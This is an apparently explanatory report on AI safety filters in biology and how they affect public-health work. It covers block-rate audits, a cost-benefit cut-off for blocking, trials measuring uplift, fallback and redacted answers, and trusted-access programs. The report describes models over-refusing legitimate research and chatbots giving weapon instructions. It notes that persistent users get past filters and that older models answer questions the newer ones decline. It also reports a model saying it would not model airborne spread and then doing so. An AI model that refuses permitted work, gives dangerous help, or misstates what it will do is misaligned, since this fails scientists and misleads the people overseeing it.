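| Surveillance reports | 100 | 95 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Outbreak investigation | 60 | 48 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
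| Laboratory diagnostics | 40 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 45% | 31% to 60% |

If surveillance makes up 80% of the agency's work, outbreaks 15% and diagnostics 5%, the weighted average is about 9%. A director who saw only that number would not know that the filter interferes with nearly half the laboratory's tasks.

The intervals use the Wilson method, which stays reliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Even if none of 50 tasks is blocked, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Running each task ten times doesn't narrow the interval much, because the extra runs give no information about other tasks, so the calculation should count tasks rather than runs. RefusalBench shows how much this can matter. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others. The interval was 15 to 30 when the analysis allowed only for repeated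 use of the same prompts, but 6 to 78 when it allowed for the small number of models.

An audit of legitimate requests doesn't measure how well a filter stops harm, since a filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score. A health agency shouldn't write dangerous prompts to find out. It can ask the developer or a specialist evaluator what share of harmful requests the filter catches, and consider that figure alongside the audit result. It should repeat the audit whenever the model or classifier changes, and every few months regardless.

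### Costs that the rate leaves out

The block rate gives every blocked request equal weight. But a fact sheet due on Friday can wait an hour, while a list of passengers to call before their connecting flight leaves cannot. The auditor should therefore record how long staff took to get a usable answer after each block, and whether it came in time. In an outbreak, that delay is a better measure of harm than the number of refusals.

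An outbreak also changes how staff spend their time. Suppose the agency in the table now spends 30% of its time on surveillance, 40% on outbreak investigation and 30% on diagnostics. The share of tasks affected by the same filter rises from about 9% to 23%, just when staff have the least time to work around it. An audit done in a quiet month should include this calculation.

Some blocks do more harm than a plain refusal. Adiniaev and colleagues consider answers cut off partway the more worrying result clinically, because the reader gets part of the information without the qualifications that usually follow. A switch to a weaker model can also do harm if staff don't notice it and trust the answer as much as usual.

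The share of legitimate requests that are blocked can also fall because users give up on the assistant. Suppose 90 analysts and 10 laboratory scientists each send ten requests a week, and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the analysts' requests and 40% of the scientists'. The overall rate is 5.8%. If the scientists stop using the assistant, the rate falls to 2%, and a developer who tracks only the overall rate would conclude that the filter had improved.

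Some of the users who leave will switch to another model. BioTIER lists 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of them, so a frustrated scientist can easily find a product with few biology safeguards, possibly outside the agency's rules on confidential data. None of the four tests followed users after a block, so they don't show how often users switch. An agency can find out by tracking monthly active users in each role and asking staff which recent tasks they did without the assistant because they expected a refusal.

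## Deciding when to block and what the user gets instead

An audit can show how often a filter blocks legitimate work, but not whether the blocks are worth the disruption. That also depends on how likely the blocked requests are to be misuse and how much harm the blocks prevent. A simple rule links these quantities. Nobody can measure its inputs well, but it still helps identify which disagreements matter.

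### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, H the harm that blocking it would avert if it is, and C the cost of blocking it if the user is legitimate. If the developer allows the request, the expected loss is pH. If the developer blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Blocking is better when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + H)

If C is 1 and H is 10,000, the developer should block any request whose probability of misuse is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Now suppose half of the misusers would get an equally good answer elsewhere. Blocking that half averts no harm, so H falls to 5,000 and the cut-off rises to 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. The developer should then answer a request with a 1 in 8,000 chance of being misuse, which it should have blocked under the lower cut-off.

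This cut-off applies to p, the probability that a request is malicious, whereas a classifier's threshold applies to its score. A classifier might score a request 0.8 for harmful content even though nearly everyone who sends such requests is a scientist. For flagged requests as a group, p is the filter's precision. In the earlier example of a million biology conversations, 10 of them malicious, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of about one in 1,050. That is well above one in 10,001, so blocking would be worthwhile even though more than 99.9% of the blocks would be mistakes.

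A word list with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate would do much worse on the same conversations. It would flag 6 malicious conversations and about 400,000 legitimate ones, so p would be about one in 67,000. The blocks would do nearly seven times as much harm as they prevented.

Even if blocking flagged requests is justified on average, it may not be justified for some of them. Suppose that the lower-scoring half of the classifier's 10,000 flags contains, on average, 0.2 malicious conversations. Each of those requests has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being misuse, so the developer should raise the classifier's threshold enough to let them through.

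C also varies between requests. If a block during an outbreak does 50 times as much harm as usual, the cut-off rises to 50/10,050, or about 0.5%, and the classifier in this example should no longer block the average request it flags. The developer can't take a user's word that there is an outbreak, but it could apply the higher cut-off to accounts it knows belong to health agencies.

C is the easiest to estimate because an agency can record lost time, although a late warning or an abandoned vaccine is hard to value. Estimating p is harder because developers rarely learn what a user intended. H is the damage from an attack multiplied by how much the answer raises the chance of one. It is the hardest to estimate because no AI-assisted biological catastrophe has happened to provide data on either factor.

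An H of 10,000 is also less extreme than it looks. If an ordinary block wastes $50 of a professional's time, that H equals $500,000. An answer would do that much expected harm if it added a one-in-200,000 chance of an attack that caused $100 billion in losses.

### How much the models help

Most of the evidence on H comes from trials that compare people using an AI model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic's early trials found little uplift. One with Claude 3 and 30 experts found no significant effect, according to the survey of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). A 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people found none either. But *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), also from Anthropic, points out that even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well. A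 lack of hands-on skill may therefore be less of a barrier than many people thought.

The results changed with the Claude 4 models in 2025. In a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written without Claude, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Each group had only eight to ten people, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work.

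Anthropic's 2026 trials tested people with more training. In one, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus, and graders counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the procedure. Anthropic reports that twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6. The earlier group had an extra day, but the reversal also suggests that chance has a large effect in groups this small.

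An exercise with a beneficial goal gave a stronger signal about Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Claude Fable 5. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to design ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic reports that two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams worked for 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better than those without.

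The crop exercise is evidence about C as well as H. If a model can save a scientist more than three months of work, blocking that scientist costs far more than $50. Both C and H therefore rise as models improve, so the cut-off does not have to fall.

Mythos 5 performed less well when the goal was harmful. Five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an external review, urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

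Two independent studies from February 2026 tested novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them problems that can be solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave them five laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

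| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Setting | Eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | A laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Assignment | Random for 47 people; the other 10 alternated between conditions | Random for everyone |
| Result with internet only | About 5% accuracy | 5 of 76 finished the core tasks (6.6%) |
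| Result with AI as well | Over 17% accuracy | 4 of 77 finished the core tasks (5.2%) |
| Estimated effect | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio; their accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline, but did no better than the internet group on one long virology task, for which everyone received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where AI might have helped most. But some models also refused to help with that task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

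In the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help people get started more than it helped them finish. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters can't explain the weak result. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues therefore could not rule out a substantial effect.

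Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model generation is unlikely to explain the gap, and the difference in tasks probably does. An AI model can supply a missing fact, but it is less useful for learning to handle cells, and both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues warn that AI may be removing one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, while Hong and colleagues argue that results on computer-based tests may overstate how much AI helps in a real laboratory.

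Neither study covers the people who may gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that someone with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more for the worst risks and will come first.

Experts predicted the laboratory results poorly. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks.

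These uncertainties greatly affect the cut-off. Suppose a misuser without AI has one chance in 100,000 of carrying out a $100 billion attack. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, blocking a misuser averts $420,000 of expected damage, or 8,400 times the $50 cost of a wrongful block. At the top of the interval (2.62), the ratio is 32,400. At the bottom (0.74), AI makes the attack less likely, and the developer should block nothing. Even with every other number fixed, the laboratory trial is therefore consistent with any policy from blocking users who have one chance in 32,000 of being misusers to never blocking anyone.

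A comparison with the internet also overstates H if other AI models would help just as much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, at helping novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The difference was not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but comparing two models can't establish that without a group that used neither.

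Other recent assessments are moderately reassuring. The 2026 threshold study included its own trial with 527 teams and found overall uplift below its threshold for concern, with biology the least worrying of the four weapon types. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

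### When a model answers too much

Models can also block too little. The Wall Street Journal, which covered the CDC's trouble with Claude, also reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had given detailed instructions to some of the hundreds of people who had asked it how to make biological weapons and poisons. Biology and terrorism experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

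OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information, and refers users to law enforcement when it considers a threat credible. Pearl's account of the Journal's reporting doesn't make clear how OpenAI detected the requests or how many people it missed.

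The executives were right to worry about wrongful refusals, which do real harm, but that is a weak reason to answer someone who openly asks for a weapon. If one in ten such people mean it, the developer should refuse whenever the harm from helping one of them (H) is more than nine times the harm from a wrongful refusal (C), and helping to poison one person does far more harm than nine wrongful refusals. The dispute over uplift matters much more for ambiguous requests, where the chance that the person means harm (p) may be one in several thousand. A general instruction to refuse less is therefore too blunt, because it also applies to people who openly ask for a weapon.

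Researchers have found that persistent users can get past the safety filters on major chatbots, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. In the rule, a block that a determined misuser can get around reduces the harm averted, just as an answer available elsewhere does. If a filter stops only a fifth of real misusers, H falls from 10,000 to 2,000. Legitimate users have less reason to keep trying, so they still lose the full benefit of an answer.

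### What to do with a flagged request

So far the choice has been between a full answer and no answer, but developers also use responses between the two. Each imposes some fraction of C on a legitimate user and prevents some fraction of H.

| Response | What a legitimate user loses | What it averts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer, plus the time to find another source | The most, unless the misuser finds another source |
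| Paused chat | Some time, then the difference in quality if an older model takes over | Whatever the older model can't or won't supply |
| Fallback | The difference in quality, sometimes without noticing | Whatever the weaker model can't or won't supply |
| Answer without the risky detail | Little on surveillance, possibly everything useful on laboratory work | The missing detail, if the misuser lacked it |
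| Human review before the answer | Hours or days of waiting, and some privacy | A great deal, if the reviewer can judge the purpose |
| Human review after the answer | Some privacy | Later misuse, but not the first answer |

Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm to a legitimate user and prevents all 10,000 units of harm from misuse (H), while a fallback does 0.2 units of harm and prevents 80% of H. The fallback is then better than a full answer once the odds of misuse exceed 0.2/8,000, or one in 40,000. A refusal is better than the fallback only when the odds exceed 0.8/2,000, or one in 2,500. Without the fallback, the developer would refuse every request with odds above one in 10,000. Adding it lets the developer intervene at lower odds and refuse much less often.

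The fallback's usefulness depends on how much weaker the second model is. Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. For questions like these, a legitimate virologist would lose little from the switch, but it would also prevent little harm. It may prevent more on long research projects, where the stronger model's advantage could be larger. Opus 5 also has its own classifiers.

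A paused chat has the same weakness if the user can continue with an older model. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, reports that the newspaper tried this with a question about a threat to crops that Claude had declined to discuss, and the older model answered in detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company deliberately offers older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information. A pause also works badly in automated software, where there may be nobody present to press the button.

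OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request alone. With safe completions, OpenAI grades the answer instead. It rewards the model for being helpful within the safety policy and penalizes it for violations, more heavily for worse ones. The model can therefore answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. This suits dual-use questions because the model doesn't have to guess the user's intentions.

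For many health users, a partial answer that omits hazardous detail is the best of the responses milder than blocking. An epidemiologist who asks how a virus spreads in hospitals loses almost nothing if the answer leaves out how to grow it. But a laboratory scientist whose virus culture has failed may need exactly the detail that the model omits. The answer should say that something is missing, or the scientist may mistake general advice for a complete diagnosis.

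It is hard to confirm that a partial answer is safe. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compared filters that could allow an answer, add a warning, remove parts or refuse, then tested whether AI models could reliably judge what information remained in edited answers. Across 7,200 judgements, none of the three model families met the standards Mahato had set in advance. A log entry marked "redacted" therefore doesn't show that the dangerous part is gone. The Star reports that ChatGPT once told a biosecurity expert it would not model how material spreads through the air, then did so anyway.

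An agency that builds its own tool on a commercial model can't choose a milder response if the provider has already refused the request. Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of one set of legitimate biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none.

Human review could save money. At five minutes a flag and $60 an hour, checking the 10,000 flags in the earlier example would cost about $50,000, a tenth of the cost of wrongly blocking them all at $50 each. But reviewers often see the same ambiguous text as the classifier, so they need other information, such as the account's history. Waiting for a reviewer may also take too long in an outbreak. Reviewing after the model has answered avoids the delay, but it comes too late if the first answer was the dangerous one, as in the ChatGPT cases.

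Zhang and colleagues suggest plausible but wrong answers as an alternative to refusals. They observed that such answers often hindered novices more than refusals did, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. That may be true of misusers, but a health worker could act on the false answer, which would do far more harm than a refusal. A developer should therefore use this response only when misuse is close to certain, if ever.

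### Restrict more, or restrict less?

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants AI companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. He gave the New York Times conversations in which leading chatbots discussed biological threats, and argued that companies can't fix dangers that no expert has warned them about. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the chats were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Sanderford said there is "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. She added that Anthropic already refuses biology prompts aggressively, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

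Esvelt and the companies disagree partly because he thinks H is larger than they do. His proposal also changes p. In the earlier example, 10 of a million biology conversations were malicious. If approval covered 90% of the legitimate conversations and no misusers, only about 100,000 unapproved conversations would remain, and the probability of misuse among them would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000. With H at 10,000, blocking all of them, without any classifier, would then prevent about as much harm as it caused. If approval covered only half of the legitimate conversations, p would be about one in 50,000, and blocking all the unapproved conversations would cause five times as much harm as it prevented.

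Esvelt's position is therefore strongest for specialised topics, where most legitimate users work for institutions that a company can check, and weakest for subjects such as symptoms and disease surveillance, which students, journalists and worried parents also ask about. Few of them would apply for approval. A broad restriction would also need an approval scheme that reached small laboratories and poorer countries.

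A case from Nigeria shows what can happen without such a scheme. After Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic there, resurged, the federal government called on scientists to develop vaccines. A vaccine researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help use the genetic diversity of local strains to choose vaccine targets. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and restricted their help. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher now plans to test the resulting design in the laboratory. The researcher supports biosecurity safeguards but asks whether these reduced the risk or merely sent a user to another system.

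Under the rule, the answer depends on how much the alternative would help misusers. If every misuser could get equally good help from DeepSeek, H would be zero and the block would be pointless. DeepSeek-V3.1's BioTIER results showed that less restricted help exists. But a less restricted model may also be less capable, and if it makes more mistakes, blocking the stronger model still averts some harm. One researcher's account isn't enough to establish how large that difference is, or whether DeepSeek's vaccine advice was sound.

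An alternative also reduces C, because a blocked researcher who finds help elsewhere loses less. If switching models halves both the harm averted (H) and the loss from a wrongful block (C), the cut-off, C/(C + H), stays the same. The argument from alternatives therefore works only if misusers find a substitute more easily than legitimate users do. That may be so, because health agencies often have rules about which products their staff can use, and misusers don't.

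Developers can also go wrong if each applies the same argument alone. When two models would give the same dangerous answer, blocking it in only one averts little harm, so each developer can conclude that its own filter is useless. But if both blocked it, the misuser would get no answer from either. Developers should therefore estimate H for a common standard as well as for their own product, and weigh against that standard the help it would deny to researchers in countries such as Nigeria whom no approval scheme yet reaches.

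## Giving verified health users wider access

Trusted access relaxes an AI model's safeguards for users or institutions whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. For example, the model could explain to a national reference laboratory why its virus culture failed, but withhold that explanation from an anonymous account. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes for the life sciences. OpenAI lists public health among its approved purposes, while Anthropic started with a set of US organisations and has given health agencies much less information.

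### How a check changes the odds

Suppose that for every misuser who sends a certain laboratory question, 5,000 legitimate users send it too. If the developer should block a question whenever the odds of misuse exceed one in 10,000, as in the earlier example, it should refuse them all. Now suppose it introduces a check that 60% of the legitimate users pass, but only 2% of misusers do. On average, 3,000 legitimate users and 0.02 misusers pass, or one misuser per 150,000 legitimate users, so the developer can answer everyone who passes. The other 2,000 legitimate users and 0.98 misusers fail, a ratio of about one misuser per 2,000 legitimate users, so the developer should still refuse that group.

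In this example, the developer can answer everyone who passes the check as long as no more than 30% of misusers do, half the rate for legitimate users. But people who pass such a check tend to have training and a laboratory, so they could do more damage with the answer. If helping one misuser did five times as much harm, the cut-off would fall to one in 50,000, and the developer should go back to refusing once more than 6% of misusers passed. Vetting therefore has to be much stricter for someone who wants help growing viruses than for someone who wants help with case counts.

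### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail, particularly for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit, have strong governance and safety oversight, and control access with "enterprise-grade security", according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

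Applicants must also prove their identity. OpenAI's application form for its ordinary models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance screening on applicants outside government who want to use GPT-Rosalind. These checks can confirm that a laboratory exists and that the applicant has authority to apply on its behalf, but not what each of its employees will do with the model.

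The stated purpose has to fit the institution's mission, and the approval covers only the activities in the application. If the information in the application changes and the customer doesn't notify OpenAI, the customer is in material breach of contract. These terms could cause trouble for a health agency, because an outbreak can change its work quickly. If an agency applied for help with surveillance reports, its approval might not cover troubleshooting a new diagnostic test, so it should describe its emergency work in the original application.

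Approved users get a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. When it released the model in June 2026, it chose not to use the automated monitors that block answers in real time on its widely available models. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For everything else, OpenAI relies mainly on choosing customers carefully and spotting misuse afterwards.

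OpenAI looks for misuse using automated classifiers, account- or organisation-level warning signs, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It considers both how risky the activity is and whether it still fits the approved purpose. Customers also have to monitor their own staff. The form for the ordinary models mentions channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use and responds to insider threats. Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected unauthorised access or misuse.

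Monitoring can conflict with patient confidentiality. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that approval does not by itself activate zero data retention (the developer keeping no copy of the exchanges). Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for its business customers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, these customers will store the data in cloud systems they control, and by default they will do any human review themselves. Many health departments would probably prefer this, although it means an institution investigates its own employees.

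If OpenAI finds a problem, it can ask for more information, narrow the customer's access, require security fixes, or revoke access. Its terms for the ordinary models allow it to suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. The addendum that applicants sign sets no notice period, so an agency could lose access during an outbreak because of a false alarm.

### Anthropic's program for life scientists

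Anthropic's safety policy already allowed trusted users to be exempted from its classifiers, but the company opened its strongest models gradually. In June 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It said it intended to expand access soon "through a broader trusted access program". By the start of September it had a Life Sciences Verification Program for the next version, Mythos 5.1, and had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government.

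Participants get the same model as Fable 5.1, but with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards remain. On Fable 5.1, questions about life-science research go to an Opus model instead.

The difference probably matters most on long projects. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models as agents on scientific research tasks. When Fable's safeguards intervened on a biology task, Opus 5 completed it, so the unrestricted model might have scored higher. Mythos 5.1 also designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. One of its strongest results was for a Nipah virus protein, so a group developing treatments for epidemic diseases has good reason to want access.

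It is less clear whether a public-health agency can get this access. Anthropic says the program is for "life sciences professionals", which should include the scientists in a state laboratory but may not include an epidemiology unit. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, without saying how many, and said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Its guidance for Fable users, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2, still describes access for verified researchers as a plan. An agency making arrangements in December 2026 therefore shouldn't count on being admitted.

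Anthropic also offers scientists cheaper use of Claude, which is separate from giving them wider access. *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team plan for lead researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, and credits of up to $50,000 per project that any researcher can apply for. Anthropic tells applicants that the credits do not exempt them from the usage policy or give them access to non-public models.

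### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI has several schemes, and they have changed quickly. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The application form for the ordinary models lists clinical and public-health work, diagnostics, vaccine development and biosafety among its approved uses. Organisations without an OpenAI account can also apply.

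In May 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to select US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* mentions early warning systems, outbreak response planning and diagnostics as possible uses. One recipient was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works to speed up vaccine development against epidemic threats, including the Ebola outbreak at the time. OpenAI said it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

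The same announcement launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for developers of defensive tools, such as those for epidemiological modelling or early detection. It is open to qualified applicants from any country. On September 11, OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide, and it now provides a managed workspace for those without an Enterprise account. A month later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only at US universities.

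By late November, GPT-Rosalind had two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, writing code and interpreting protocols. The Research tier covers "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. It includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to "a limited set" of approved organisations.

Discovery would probably suit a surveillance or outbreak team, while a laboratory that works with live viruses may need Research. Discovery has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring, so the decision not to block answers in real time may not apply to it. Applicants should ask which blocks remain in the tier they are offered and, for the newest model, also consult OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

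| Scheme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | How many admitted | Public-health agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals, at first only in US organisations | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards for professional research | "First participants", no number | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's trusted access to ordinary models | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a biology purpose that fits their mission | Ordinary models for the approved biology work | No number | Yes, public-health work is an approved use |
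| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide, with a separate route for select US and allied government bodies | Models built for advanced biology, in two tiers | "A limited set" for the newest model, no number | Yes, if OpenAI approves the mission |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools worldwide | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | A first group of organisations, no total | Yes, if they are building such a tool |

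OpenAI invites government and public-health teams to request access to GPT-Rosalind, but approval covers only internal work by authorised staff. A state health department couldn't share its access with county departments or use the model to run a public advice service. Approval for ChatGPT also doesn't extend to the API, and customers can't use GPT-Rosalind through Amazon Bedrock. An agency that gets its AI tools from a cloud supplier may therefore need a new contract.

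### Controlling tools and data

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet only their own customers, but some outside proposals would also control specialised tools and the data used to train models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed managed access for biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins. Access would depend on the tool's risk and the user's credentials.

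Managed access would extend vetting to tools that a chatbot's filters don't cover. But many of their developers are university groups, which often publish their models for anyone to download. Such a group may have nobody to examine applications, and it can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. A health agency might also have to apply separately for each tool, unless the developers agreed to accept one another's checks.

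In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict training data by tier, with tighter control over the biological data that could give a model the most dangerous abilities. Filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this could work, even for open-weight models, but restrictions can't withdraw data that are already public.

A model that was never trained on restricted data can't explain it even to a verified virologist. To serve that user, a developer would have to train a second model on the data and control who could use it, which again requires vetting. Data levels could also affect health agencies that produce data. During an outbreak, laboratories often share findings about a virus within days, so someone would have to assign a level just as fast. If Claude or ChatGPT has blocked a health worker's question, only the company's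 own access scheme offers immediate help.

### What credentials can't establish

Vetting works less well if some of the people who pass it mean harm. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases involving working scientists, and about 35 worrying research efforts in 30 days. The company says it could not determine what these people intended.

The report therefore can't provide a base rate of misuse, because anywhere from none to all of the 35 efforts could have been legitimate research that looked alarming. It does show that credentials are weak evidence of a user's purpose. If a company can't determine the purpose of research after seeing how someone used its model, it is even less likely to determine it from an application form filled in beforehand. Esvelt's proposal to reserve more biological information for approved users has the same weakness.

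Verification still makes users easier to trace and gives the developer a contact at the user's institution. The institution can confirm whether a biosafety committee approved a project and whether the user works on it. That wouldn't expose every malicious insider, but it could clear many legitimate scientists quickly. Developers could call the institution before suspending an account, unless they saw an immediate danger.

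Institutions can also reduce the risk by giving wider access only to people who need it, which OpenAI requires for GPT-Rosalind. If 10 of an agency's 500 employees troubleshoot virus cultures, unlocking help with that work for those 10 instead of all 500 leaves 98% fewer accounts for an insider to abuse or an outsider to steal. The agency's epidemiologists don't need wider access if the ordinary classifier handles their questions properly.

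### Who gets left out

The requirements favour large institutions. OpenAI's form for the ordinary models refers to separating the duties of privileged staff, which a district laboratory with four employees can hardly do. The form also makes the customer cover certain legal claims arising from use that breaches the terms. It exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to this, but not laboratories run by charities.

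Suppose 800 legitimate laboratory scientists work at large institutions and 200 at small ones, and a scheme admits 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second. It admits 760 of the 1,000 overall, but 160 of the 240 left out work at small institutions, which employ only a fifth of all the scientists. If the developer then tightens the filters for everyone without approval, most of the legitimate scientists affected will be at small institutions.

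Laboratories in poorer countries may face the same obstacles as well as geographic limits. In September, Anthropic's program was open only to US organisations, so the Nigerian Lassa fever researcher whom Claude restricted could not have used it. GPT-Rosalind is available worldwide, but the researcher's institution would have to meet OpenAI's security requirements and pay for the model unless it was sponsored.

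A national public-health institute or an international body could vouch for small laboratories and run the security controls for them. OpenAI would have to approve this arrangement because it prohibits sharing access with outsiders. Developers could also accept evidence that laboratories already have, such as a licence from the health ministry or membership of a World Health Organization laboratory network.

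Even a vetted institution can lose access because of its employees' nationality. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. Aldane's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that the government cited national security.

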